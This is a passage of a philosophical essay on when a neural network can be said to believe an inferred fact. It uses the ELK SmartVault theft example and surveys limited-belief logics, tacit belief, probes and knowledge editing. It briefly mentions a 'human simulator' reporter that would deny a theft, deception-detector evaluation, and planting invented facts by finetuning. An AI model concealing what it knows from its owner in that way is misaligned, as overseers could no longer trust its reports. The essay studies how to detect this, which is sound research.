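A stricter rule also requires the network to use the fact. To test this, an experimenter can change the encoded value and check whether later computation changes to match. If changing p1 in the activations changes the forecast for the track counter, p1 passes. In the unchained version the theft fails, because the only way to change the probe's reading is to change the premises, and any effect on the forecasts comes from them. But the theft may also fail in the computed version, because no sensor forecast needed it. If "used" means used in the forecasts, the rule excludes the kind of knowledge that ELK is meant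 to recover. If any later computation counts as use, the theft may pass, but only if something in the network reads it.

Under the remaining candidate, a fact is in the base if the system states it when asked. This is easiest to apply to a language model, which can answer in words, while the predictor would need a reporter. The answer must also be honest, since a human simulator would deny the theft in both versions. Even an honest answer does not show when the system drew the conclusion. A model that has never combined the four facts may do so when it reads the question, and then correctly answer that the diamond has been stolen.

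Here is how the three rules classify the facts if answers are honest and "used" means used in the forecasts:

| Fact | Decodable with a linear probe | Decodable and used | Stated when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1, in either version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The theft, computed version | Yes | No | Yes |
| The theft, unchained version | Yes | No | Only if the system infers it before answering |

The rules give the same answer for p1 but differ on the theft. The first two also give the same answer for both versions of the story, so neither distinguishes a conclusion the predictor has drawn from one it hasn't. To make that distinction, an experimenter would have to find a pattern in the activations that tracks the theft separately from the premises, such as one that can change while p1 to p4 stay the same.

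Asking can separate the two versions only if the system can't make the inference after it reads the question. Lorini and Song's notion of explicit belief as instantly accessible seems to rule out such later inference, but no answer from a network is instant. Even a one-word reply takes a forward pass, which may be enough for three easy steps, and a chain of thought allows many more. Whether the theft is in the base therefore depends on how much computation we allow between the question and the answer.

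## Belief relative to a budget of reasoning

If the theft's place in the predictor's base depends on how much computation we allow, an account of belief can include that computation. Several accounts do this by adding a reasoner, so that an agent believes whatever its reasoner can derive from the base with the rules or effort available. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, argues that possible-worlds theories describe beliefs but not the inference that creates them, so it is unsurprising if they imply that agents infer everything in zero time. Students who accept the axiom of choice, for example, do not automatically infer that every set can be well-ordered, although the axiom entails it. Haas wants a theory that separates hard inferences from easy ones and makes what people infer depend on what they are trying to find out.

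### A base and a set of rules

In *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, Konolige (1984) represents an agent by a set of initial beliefs and a deduction process consisting of inference rules. The agent believes every sentence it can derive from its initial beliefs by applying the rules any number of times. The rules may be incomplete, so the agent need not believe every logical consequence of its beliefs, as a logically omniscient agent would.

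In the earlier example of seven clauses, p1 to p4 and c1 to c3, c1 amounts to "if p1 and p2, then the diamond is in the bay", and c2 and c3 work in the same way. Chaining is the rule that derives a conditional's conclusion from the conditional and all its conditions. An agent whose rules include chaining believes that the diamond is in the bay, that it is on the van and that someone has stolen it, whereas an agent with no rules believes none of these. An agent can't use chaining to conclude that the diamond is in the bay without also concluding that it is on the van, because the model applies each rule as often as it can.

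This makes the model a poor fit for the unchained predictor. To keep the theft out of the predictor's beliefs, we would have to remove chaining from its rules, but then it could never chain anything. A real network might well combine a cart's speed with its starting point to forecast when it will reach the next counter, yet never combine these four facts. Konolige's model can describe an agent that lacks a kind of inference, but not one that could make a particular inference and hasn't.

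Klassen reports another complaint, which Levesque made in 1984, that the choice of rules is ad hoc. An engineer at least chooses the rules for a program, but nobody chooses a trained network's rules, and it is unclear what would count as finding them.

### Asking a belief machine

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, leave the reasoner's workings open. Each agent has a belief machine, which can be any mechanism that stores information and always answers a query in a finite time. Two functions describe it:

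- TELL(S, φ) is the state the machine enters if it receives the sentence φ while in state S.
- ASK(S, φ) is its answer, yes or no, to the query φ in state S.

An agent whose machine is in state S believes φ exactly when ASK(S, φ) = yes.

In Kaplan and Schubert's account, the machine is supposed to cover only the inferences an agent makes without conscious effort. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will maintain that they have long known the answer, even if they have never considered the question. Most have to work out whether 97 is prime, and say afterwards that they now know. This extra work takes place outside the machine. The agent then TELLs the machine the result, and the agent's beliefs change.

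Kaplan and Schubert's example of a simple machine stores a list of clauses and answers queries by the same clause comparison as Levesque's 1984 logic, so it answers no when we ask about the theft. A machine that also chained the rules would answer yes. We can't apply the definition until we specify the machine. Kaplan and Schubert think this is correct, since they see no reason why a simple set of logical constraints should describe what is easy for a complicated mechanism.

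It isn't obvious which machine to specify for the predictor, though. The predictor outputs sensor forecasts and never receives a query about a theft. Any ASK function has to be supplied by someone else, and two people could supply different ones for the same network.

A limit on the number of inference steps also means that TELLing a machine something it already believes can change its other beliefs. Suppose a machine can apply chaining once per query. It answers yes to "the diamond is in the bay" but no to "the diamond is on the van", which takes two applications. If it is then TELLed that the diamond is in the bay, that sentence is stored, the van is only one application away, and the answer changes to yes. Kaplan and Schubert's proof that one agent can soundly work out another's beliefs by simulating its machine applies only to machines whose beliefs do not change in this way. A reasoner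 with a fixed limit fails this condition whenever it can store a conclusion and start again, as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought.

### Levels that count case splits

Levesque's 1984 logic does not guarantee explicit belief in the theft, but a logic that Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque published in 2004 does. In *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, they observe that sentences containing "or" are mainly used to express either rules or incomplete knowledge. An agent can use rules, such as c1 to c3, by chaining. With incomplete knowledge, for instance that the diamond is on one of two vans, an agent may have to consider each case separately. They argue that reasoning by cases causes the computational problem, so their logic limits it but puts no limit on chaining.

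The free part is unit propagation. Whenever the base contains a simple sentence and a clause that has its negation as a part, we strike out that part and add what is left to the base. We do the same when the base contains the negation and the clause contains the simple sentence. For the theft this goes as follows:

- p1 and p2 strike out two parts of c1, which leaves "the diamond is in the bay".
- That and p3 strike out two parts of c2, which leaves "it is on the van".
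- That and p4 strike out two parts of c3, which leaves "someone has stolen it".

An agent believes a clause at level 0 if unit propagation produces that clause or some part of it. It believes a sentence at level k if the base contains a clause such that the agent believes the sentence at level k − 1 whichever part of the clause we add to the base. Further rules cover compound sentences. For example, an agent believes "p and q" at a level when it believes both p and q at that level. The unchained predictor therefore believes at level 0, with no case splits, that the theft happened, and would do so even if the chain had a thousand links.

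To get a theft at level 1, suppose the loaders put everything in the bay onto one of two vans, the predictor does not represent which van, and both leave with unauthorised drivers. Unit propagation derives "the diamond is on the first van or on the second" and stops. If we assume the diamond is on the first van, unit propagation derives the theft, and the same holds for the second van, so one case split is enough. To a person, this looks no harder than the original theft and much easier than a thousand-link chain. Level measures one source of difficulty, which may not be the one that matters for a particular reasoner.

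Liu and colleagues also give two lists of eight three-part clauses. The lists look very similar, but only one entails that some individual has both of two properties. An agent with that list believes this at level 8 but not at level 7. Because the clauses contain no negations, the entailment relation behind Levesque's 1984 logic coincides with classical entailment here. An agent that reasoned perfectly by that relation would have to solve the puzzle but could miss the theft, which seems backwards.

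Effort adds up in this logic. If an agent believes a simple sentence p at level i, and "if p then q" at level j, where q is a clause, it is sure to believe q at level i + j, but may not believe it at any lower level. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent believes both premises at level 1 but does not believe q at that level, because each premise needs its own split. A series of inferences that each take a little effort can therefore take a lot together. This blocks the argument by which Elga and Rayo showed that a single credence function that respects every easy inference must also respect the hard ones. Chaining, however, takes no effort, so even a thousand chaining steps add none.

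Klassen and colleagues keep the levels but represent the agent's state with sets of partial descriptions of the world instead of clauses. They also change how the agent splits cases, so that it supposes some simple sentence is true and then that it is false. One of their reasons is an odd result in earlier logics of this kind, in which someone who believes at level 0 that the weather will be either hot and wet or cold and dry has to believe one of the two in particular. In the new logic the agent can leave open which it will be.

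Each level contains everything in the levels below it, and every belief at any level follows logically from the agent's information. If that information is finite, every consequence also appears at some level, so the levels approach logical omniscience as k increases. For a fixed k, and sentences in a suitable form, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a sentence is in level k. Roughly, with n simple sentences to choose from at each of k nested splits, there are at most (2n)^k combinations to try, a number that grows polynomially with n but exponentially with k.

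Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi derive a similar measure from proof theory. In *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2009), they distinguish actual information, which the premises supply, from virtual information, which a reasoner assumes for the sake of argument and later discards. Inferences at depth 0 use only actual information, and depth k allows k nested assumptions. The theft is at depth 0 because each conclusion follows from things already established. The theft with two vans needs one assumption about which van carries the diamond, so it is at depth 1.

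### Taking a step

Other logics describe how beliefs grow as an agent reasons. In the step logic of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, which Klassen summarises, the agent's beliefs at each step include whatever it can derive from the previous step's beliefs and observations by applying a rule once. If chaining is the rule, then after one step the predictor believes that the diamond is in the bay, after two that it is on the van, and after three that someone has stolen it.

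Even this count depends on the rule. If each application can strike only one part out of one clause, the derivation takes six applications, two for each of c1, c2 and c3. Step logic lets different applications run in parallel, so p1, p3 and p4 can each strike out a part at the first step, and the conclusion about the theft appears at the fourth step.

Ho Ngoc Duc's 2001 thesis attaches numbers directly to knowledge, as bounds on the time an agent would need to verify a sentence. But, as Klassen notes, the user has to provide the functions that give each sentence's verification time, and most of the account depends on those functions.

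*A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) includes mental operations in the language of its logic. An agent has explicit beliefs in working memory and background knowledge in long-term memory. It can add a belief by perception, forget one, or join two beliefs with "and". It can also infer ψ from an explicit belief φ if its background knowledge contains "if φ then ψ".

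They illustrate this with two robots caring for a person who signals with a coloured lamp. A red light means that the person needs help, and a green light means that they want to rest undisturbed. Both robots know the meaning of red, but only the first knows the meaning of green. When the light turns red, both believe that it is red, but they believe that the person needs help only after performing the inference. When the light turns green, the same kind of operation leads the first robot to believe that the person wants to rest, but gives the second no new belief.

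If the predictor explicitly believes p1 to p4 and has c1 to c3 as background knowledge, it needs three operations to join the four facts and one to infer the theft. The bay and the van need not appear in the intermediate steps. Although forming explicit beliefs takes effort in their logic, Balbiani and colleagues assume that background knowledge, which is held in long-term memory, already includes all its own consequences. The agent can therefore simply retrieve the rule "if p1, p2, p3 and p4, someone has stolen the diamond". The same assumption would let an agent get from the axioms of arithmetic to a theorem in one operation, however long the proof.

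Here are the costs of the original theft on these accounts:

| Account | What costs nothing | Cost of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Levesque's 1984 logic | Comparing clauses | Belief never guaranteed |
| Konolige, with chaining as a rule | Every application of the rules | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Unit propagation | None (level 0) |
| Step logic, with chaining | Running rules in parallel | 3 steps |
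| Step logic, striking out one part at a time | Running rules in parallel | 4 steps |
| Balbiani and colleagues | Deduction within background knowledge | 4 operations |

The seven clauses are the same in every row, so a number of steps means little until we know which steps count. There can be good reasons not to count some of them. Klassen cites an argument by James Crawford and David Etherington that a theory of tractable inference should include unit propagation even when the chains are long, and a computer can carry it out in time proportional to the size of the base. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't follow chains of unlimited length in one pass, so for that network the links do count.

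### Proof length, primes and phone numbers

Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the size of the problem. Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience via Proof Complexity* (2006), use it to test whether a logic of knowledge is omniscient. A logic is not omniscient if, for every valid claim of the form "F is known", F has a proof whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the claim. Standard logics of knowledge are omniscient by this test, given widely held conjectures about complexity, because a short sentence may have only enormous proofs.

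Claims of the form "t is a justification for F" do better. The term t records how F is derived from other things the agent accepts. A longer derivation needs a longer t, so the claim grows with the reasoning behind it, and Artemov and Kuznets show that systems built on such claims pass the test. For the theft, t would mention the four facts, the three rules and the order in which to combine them. In the computed version of the story, the network has at least gone through something that t could describe, while in the unchained version t is only something an outsider could write down. But the test is about growth over longer and longer sentences, so it doesn't determine whether an agent knows one particular conclusion three steps away.

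Having a procedure that would find an answer is not enough for knowing the answer. Scott Aaronson gives an example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), when the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Testing each larger number in turn would certainly find the next prime. But nobody would say that we know this prime, which would be a new record if we did. Aaronson's explanation is that we can compute the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, whereas we know of no comparably efficient method that provably finds the next prime.

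*Belief and Incompleteness* describes the same mistake in a story about chess. One agent reasons that chess is a finite game, so the rules determine whether White can force a win from the start. When it learns that a second agent knows the rules, it concludes that the second agent knows whether White can win. The second agent draws the same conclusion about itself, although it could never carry out the computation.

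Ordinary usage often sets a stricter standard for knowledge than being able to compute the answer efficiently. Haas notes that we don't say you know Mary's phone number if you know only that it equals six times thirty-one squared. Anyone can work out in under a minute that this is 5766, but you can't dial the number until you have. By Aaronson's standard you would seem to know it already, because you can compute the digits efficiently from the description. Whether you count as knowing something probably depends on what the knowledge is for. Haas imagines someone lost in a strange city with John. The person tells John that they don't know where the two of them are, then phones Mary for directions. When Mary asks whether they know where John is, the person can truthfully say yes, because John is standing next to them.

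Like the phone number, the theft takes very little work to find. If knowledge only requires that an efficient procedure exist, the unchained predictor knows about the theft. But if the knowledge has to be ready when the owner decides whether to veto, somebody must take the three steps first.

### Any cut-off looks arbitrary

If what an agent believes depends on effort, there should apparently be a limit beyond which a consequence no longer counts as a belief, but any particular limit is hard to defend. Kaplan and Schubert's examples already differ by degree, since the longer people take to answer, the less likely they are to claim that they knew all along. Showing that 97 is prime takes four easy divisions, by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and there is no obvious reason why four steps should be too many for belief if three are not.

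Conclusions that are easy to check but hard to find are also a problem for a single cut-off. Someone who tests 8,633 by dividing it by each prime in turn reaches the factor 89 at the twenty-fourth attempt. Given 89, one division shows that 8,633 is not prime. The conclusion could therefore count as taking either 1 division or 24, depending on whether the search is included. Case splits raise the same problem, because a conclusion is much easier to confirm once someone has said which cases to consider.

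Inferring the theft takes three steps only if something has already picked out the right four facts, and there are about 41 billion ways to choose four facts from a thousand. A reasoner doesn't need to try them all, because the rules indicate which facts belong together, and a reasoner asked about theft can work backwards from c3. But the predictor isn't asked about theft, and nothing in its task singles out theft from everything else its information implies. So a budget has to specify what prompts the reasoning as well as how much reasoning is allowed.

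The best reply to the threshold objection is to drop the cut-off and treat belief as relative to a budget of reasoning. Klassen and colleagues take this view when they say that logics with levels describe what agents would believe if they put in a given amount of effort, not what they do believe. An agent needs some other mechanism to decide how much effort a situation calls for. The question "Does the predictor believe in the theft?" is then incomplete, like asking whether the station is near without saying whether one is walking or driving.

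A complete answer might be that, given the question and counting each application of chaining as one step, the unchained predictor believes in the theft on a budget of three steps but not on a budget of two. The computed predictor already has the theft in its base, so it believes in it on a budget of zero. The budget therefore distinguishes the two predictors only if it counts chaining steps. Liu and colleagues' level 0 does not distinguish them. To determine what a particular network has worked out, we should treat as free exactly the steps it took.

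A critic could still object that this answers a different question. The owner asked what the predictor believes and has learned what it would believe if it reasoned further. For a person, that answer may be close enough, because people can choose to think for longer. The predictor's computation ends when it has produced its forecasts. To give it three more steps, we have to attach something that performs them, and the result then describes the enlarged system. This objection seems to me correct for any budget larger than the system can use on its own, but belief relative to a budget within that limit is still well defined.

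Belief relative to a budget also allows the answer "I don't know". Klassen and colleagues describe a 1987 proposal by Rohit Parikh in which an agent has a database and a procedure that takes a question and a resource limit. If the procedure reaches the limit before finding an answer, it returns "I don't know". It may also update the database, so a well-chosen series of questions can lead the agent to something it already knew implicitly. More reasoning won't always help. In John McCarthy's example, you can be sure that reasoning alone will never tell you whether the president is standing right now. A predictor's owner would want to know whether "I don't know" means that the predictor lacks the information or only that the procedure reached its limit.

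The budget also affects what can be inferred from a missing report. Klassen discusses an example from Robert Moore, in which someone concludes that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one. Klassen suggests that "he would know" usually means it would be obvious to him. The owner of the SmartVault might take the absence of a theft report as evidence that there was no theft. That inference is good only if any theft would be obvious within the budget the system has used. A theft that takes three steps of reasoning to infer would not be obvious to a predictor that has taken none of those steps.

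## Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

We can work out what the predictor would believe after three more steps of reasoning without knowing what it believes before it takes them. People seem to hold some beliefs before they ever consider them, and philosophers call these beliefs tacit. Daniel Dennett's example is that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Hardly anyone has considered this, but people agree as soon as you ask them, and few would say that they have only just come to believe it.

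If people have tacit beliefs, they have a huge number of them. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, imagines Cynthia, who knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She would agree that she has fewer than 100 bottles of beer in there, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even without these numerical beliefs, nine features such as location, price and brand, with ten possible values each, give a billion closely related beliefs. Storing one in a hundred of them would take ten million representations for one trivial fact. So either people can believe things they have not stored, or they believe far less than they would agree to. The same choice applies to the unchained predictor and the theft.

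### Holding a belief and being ready to form one

At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of their beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely comes to mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent, and the rest of the time it is dispositional.

In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi argued that a dispositional belief differs from a disposition to believe. Any disposition manifests under certain conditions, as when a fragile glass breaks because someone drops it. Asking Harry about plaid ties brings to mind a belief he already had, whereas asking someone about a matter they have never considered may cause them to form a new belief. Both people may answer promptly and confidently.

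Schwitzgebel illustrates the distinction with the number 112. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But before doing the sum, most people did not believe this and were only disposed to believe it.

The difference is between retrieving an answer and constructing one. A computer that displays a total may have read it from a file or added it up, and the screen looks the same either way. To tell which happened, we need evidence about the computer's state before it was asked. Schwitzgebel mentions two signs, besides ready agreement, that Cynthia believes she has fewer than 100 beers. She would be surprised to learn otherwise, and she relies on it when she acts. Surprise seems to separate the other examples too. A zebra in an overcoat would surprise people who had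 never thought about what zebras wear, whereas someone who hasn't done the sum would not be surprised to read the false claim that 112 is divisible by 3.

On Audi's distinction, the computed predictor already believes in the theft, if it has beliefs at all. The unchained predictor has at most a disposition to believe in it. Whether it has that disposition depends on whether some input would make it take the missing steps, even if it never receives that input, just as a glass is fragile even in a padded box. Suppose we lengthen the plan so that the van passes a checkpoint with a scanner that detects diamonds. If the predictor now works out that the diamond is on the van, it was already disposed to form that belief. If it only guesses from how often vans carry diamonds, it may lack the disposition and have only information from which some other system could form the belief.

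However, the scanner is a poor test of what the predictor believed about the original plan. A predictor that locates the diamond will give a low probability to an empty scan, which is roughly what it means for a predictor to find one surprising. But it may have located the diamond only because doing so helped it predict the scan. The atoms-only predictor would also forecast the scan correctly, by simulating the beam and the carbon atoms, without forming any belief about a diamond.

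### Stored beliefs and their obvious consequences

Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations have usually wanted to count tacit beliefs as real beliefs. On the view that Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986) helped to develop, people store a limited number of core beliefs and also believe what obviously follows from them. Gilbert Harman (1986) similarly held that someone who explicitly believes that the Earth has exactly one sun also implicitly believes that it does not have two, because this is so easy to infer. He added that some beliefs, such as the belief that one is justified, are implicit in the act of believing rather than in what one believes. Harman's notion of implicit belief is much narrower than Levesque's.

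The three steps needed to infer the theft are extremely obvious, so this view seems to make the theft a tacit belief of the unchained predictor and a core belief of the computed one. In the atoms-only version, the predictor has neither a tacit nor a core belief in the theft, because no short chain of inference leads from a list of atoms to a theft.

However, the verdict on the unchained predictor assumes that the inference is obvious to the predictor, not only to a person. If a reader saw an obvious consequence of two books that nobody had read together, we would not conclude that the library had believed it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models, like printing presses, only transmit what people have written. They first defend it, arguing that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning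 from human text, and then raise a separate difficulty for it. If a network is like a library, the tacit beliefs belong to its readers. To credit the network with them, we would have to show that its own machinery is ready to make the inference, which is in doubt in the unchained version.

Lycan himself raised difficulties for simple definitions of tacit belief. Suppose people tacitly believe whatever they would agree to if asked. Then an opinionated man who makes up his mind as soon as he hears a question would already have believed his answer. We could add that the belief must follow quickly from stored ones, which handles the opinionated man but not the case of 112. This condition also brings back the problem of where to put a cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no sharp line between what people believe tacitly and what they could merely derive.

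In 1992, Mark Crimmins proposed that people tacitly believe something if it is as if they believed it explicitly. Someone who has never thought about whether zebras wear clothes behaves and reasons like someone who has stored the fact that they don't, but someone who has to add up the digits of 112 does not behave like someone who already knew the answer. Crimmins's proposal seems right about both examples, but for the predictor it matters which dispositions we compare. The unchained predictor makes the same forecasts as the computed one, so judged by forecasts alone, it is as if it believed the theft had happened, but its forecasts would also be the same if it believed that the thief was left-handed.

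A wider comparison would include the inferences that each predictor is disposed to make. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that believing it is raining typically involves a disposition to treat this as true in any reasoning where it is relevant. Only the computed predictor can use the theft as a premise, for instance to infer that the owner will call the police. So on this wider comparison, the unchained predictor does not reason as if it explicitly believed that the theft had happened.

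Some tacit beliefs may need no inference because of the format in which people store information. If you move a mountain north on a map, you also change its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis. Several philosophers have argued that people represent much of what they believe in this map-like way, which would explain how so many beliefs can change at once without effort. If the predictor kept one plan of the site, with the diamond drawn on the insert, moving the insert to the bay would move the diamond too. The unchained predictor has something more like four separate plans, one for each sensor, and has not combined them. Even a single plan would show only who drove off with the diamond, and classifying this as theft would take a further step.

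Schwitzgebel thinks the division into core and tacit beliefs is a mistake. Cynthia may have stored that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, or both. She may also have stored neither, if both follow from something else she has stored. He sees no evidence from cognitive science for a sharp division and doubts that existing methods could find any. If she answered questions about beer and about Lucky Lager at different speeds, the difference could come from how long it takes to process the words. His argument is about people, whose stored representations nobody can inspect or alter one by one. It carries less weight for a network, where an experimenter can try to do both.

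### Belief as a pattern

Schwitzgebel's own view avoids the question of what is stored. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he argues that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways that go with believing it. People can have only some of these dispositions. In such in-between cases, he argues, it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it, and no hidden fact settles the matter.

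Suppose a language model reads p1 to p4 in the middle of a long report. If we ask whether anyone has stolen the diamond, it says yes, but if we ask it to draft next week's schedule, it puts the diamond on display on Tuesday. On Schwitzgebel's view, once we have described both dispositions, there is nothing more to say about whether the model believes the diamond was stolen. This is a reasonable answer for an owner, who can ask for the particular disposition they need. A veto requires correct answers to direct questions, not good schedules. The account suits the predictor less well, since the predictor cannot agree, feel surprise or talk to itself. Almost all its dispositions are to make forecasts, and these are the same in the computed and unchained versions. If the atoms-only version forecasts equally well, its profile also looks much the same.

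In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts anything as a believer if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It has a particular belief if attributing that belief helps to capture a pattern in its behaviour. He gives the example of a chess program that nearly always tries to bring its queen out early, though no line of its code contains this aim or quickly implies it. Such a belief would be neither a core belief nor an obvious consequence of one.

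For the same reason, the atoms-only predictor can count as believing p1. It has no variable for a cart, but an observer might find it easiest to predict its forecast for the track counter by assuming it expects a cart. But attributing a belief about the theft does not help predict any sensor forecast in any of the three versions. If two equally good interpretations disagree about this belief, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is right.

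It is unclear how far language models behave as stably as such accounts require. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that Dennett's approach and the more behavioural forms of dispositionalism both attribute beliefs according to how an agent is disposed to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but find the evidence about the models' dispositions to act inconclusive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a version of Dennett's approach, on which an explicit representation may be enough for belief but is not necessary. It also warns that a language model's beliefs change easily with context. A question changes the context, so asking about the theft may produce the pattern that the question was meant to detect.

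An older proposal, from McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), combines behaviour with what happens inside the machine. McCarthy held that we may ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and that this is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, an engineer can often find a fault in a system that shares one computer among many users by asking what the system wrongly believes, such as that a user has exhausted their quota. McCarthy even ascribes beliefs to a simple thermostat, but only that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and none about whether the heating is on.

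He lists criteria for judging a whole ascription of beliefs rather than defining belief directly. An ascription is a rule that determines which sentences the machine believes in each of its states. We choose the language of these sentences for our own convenience, and the machine need not represent them. Two of his criteria matter most for tacit belief. The beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another, but we should ascribe only as many as are needed to account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

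In the computed version, the predictor represents the theft because it represents the diamond on the van, so we need to ascribe belief in the theft to account for its internal changes. In the unchained version, the two criteria conflict. The theft is an obvious consequence of p1 to p4 and the linking rules, but nothing in the predictor depends on it, so the simplest ascription leaves it out. Under McCarthy's rule, a machine has a belief only if every reasonably good ascription includes it. At least one good ascription omits the theft, so the unchained predictor does not believe in it. Neither does the atoms-only predictor, even if every good ascription includes p1.

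McCarthy's account is the most useful for the SmartVault among those that look for patterns, because it lets us distinguish the computed version from the unchained one without requiring the predictor to store sentences. However, we can apply it only if we know which internal changes took place.

### Telling retrieval from construction in a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's occurrent beliefs are in its activations and its dispositional beliefs are in its weights. This is natural for a fact like the capital of France, which a language model learned in training and can use at any time. But it does not separate dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe, because the weights also contain whatever disposes the network to form new beliefs. The weights that let a model complete "The capital of France is" also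 let it add up the digits of 112. A conventional computer can store its files separately from the program that works on them, but an ordinary network has no separate store and no process that only looks things up.

The four facts about the van are in the activations because they concern one particular plan, so any belief the predictor forms about the theft lasts only as long as those activations do. If someone runs the predictor on the same plan tomorrow, it has to form the belief again. In this respect even the computed predictor is unlike Harry, who keeps his opinion of plaid ties while he sleeps.

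Recalling a familiar fact also takes computation. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in different places to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from restoring activations in the last layer, restoring certain activations in a middle layer had the largest effect. This suggests where the model has the information, but it does not establish that the model retrieved the answer rather than inferring it from other facts. Restoring a layer's activations could bring "Paris" back in either case.

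The order in which a language model reads gives better evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that, in the usual design, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a text gives p1 to p4 and then asks about a theft. The activations at the tokens for p1 to p4 cannot depend on the question, so if they represent the theft, the model drew the conclusion before it read the question. Activations at later tokens may represent a conclusion the model drew in response to the question.

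A probe that detects the theft in the earlier tokens may only be combining the premises itself, so an experimenter should also change a candidate pattern for the theft in those tokens while leaving p1 to p4 unchanged. If the model's answer changes to match, the model was probably using a conclusion it already had. If the answer changes only when the experimenter alters a premise, the model probably derived the conclusion after reading the question. This second inference is less certain because a model that has lost a stored conclusion may be able to derive it again.

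In the SmartVault, only the reporter receives the question. If the predictor stays fixed and finishes its forecasts before the question arrives, anything constructed afterwards comes from the reporter. Reading order does not help with facts that a model learned in training, because the weights already contain them before the model reads the text. An experimenter can instead plant a new fact or edit an old one and see which of its consequences also change.

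Another possible sign is the layer at which an answer appears. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark that as sentences combine more claims with words such as "and" and "or", probes for their truth work better at later layers. They suggest that a model might first evaluate A, then B, and only then "A and B". If so, the model would be constructing its answer over several layers. But it may also need more layers to understand a longer sentence, whatever it already believes about it. Schwitzgebel's objection to timing Cynthia's answers applies here too, although an experimenter can reduce the problem by comparing sentences of the same length and structure.

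Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be coherent, uniform across topics, and accurate where we expect the model to be right, and the model should use it to produce its output. Coherence includes what they call richness. If a method measures the model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two sentences joined by "and".

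But to apply such a method to "p1 and p2", an experimenter has to give the model that sentence, and doing so may cause the model to combine the two facts. Richness is therefore a reasonable condition on a method for measuring how a model assesses a sentence, but the condition can be met even if the model has only a disposition to believe the sentence.

Some probes have failed on much simpler consequences. Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier team's probes on a dataset of common facts after adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. They conclude that a probe can be accurate on its original dataset by detecting a feature that merely coincides with truth there. When a probe fails to find a conclusion in a network, the probe may therefore be at fault,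 and these results need not mean that the models lack even the tacit belief that a sentence is true when its negation is false.

Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, thought logging. A thought logger would take a complete description of a network's computation and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He notes that a full log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests, among other options, logging only active judgments or searching for attitudes that meet a chosen criterion. In the unchained version, a log of active judgments would include p1 to p4 but not the theft. A search for anything to do with theft could find it, but only if the search procedure combined the four facts itself. The log would then contain a judgment that the predictor had never made.

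## Testing networks with planted and edited facts

If believing something includes being ready to use its consequences, an experimenter can test for belief by planting a new fact in a network and seeing which consequences appear in its output. Invented facts suit this best, because the experimenter can check everything the training data contains about a person who doesn't exist. With a real fact such as "Paris is in France", nobody knows how many of the consequences were already in the training data.

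### Two ways to plant a fact

Knowledge editing changes a network's weights directly. A method called ROME finds a layer where the network seems to hold a fact, then adjusts that layer so that, for example, the network answers "Rome" instead of "Paris" when asked where the Louvre is. MEMIT, which extends ROME, adjusts several layers and can insert many facts at once. These methods need access to the weights, so researchers can't use them on models available only as online services.

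The alternative, synthetic document finetuning, is to train the network further on invented documents. Another language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that treat the fact as true. Each set of facts needs a new training run, but the network learns them in roughly the way it learned everything else it knows.

Experimenters often compare these methods with putting the fact in the prompt (the text a language model receives before it answers), which changes none of the model's weights.

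### Edits that do not spread

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still name Prince's other sibling, Tyka Nelson, and give the same answer as before about who his mother is. Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model could state the new fact, and a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit.

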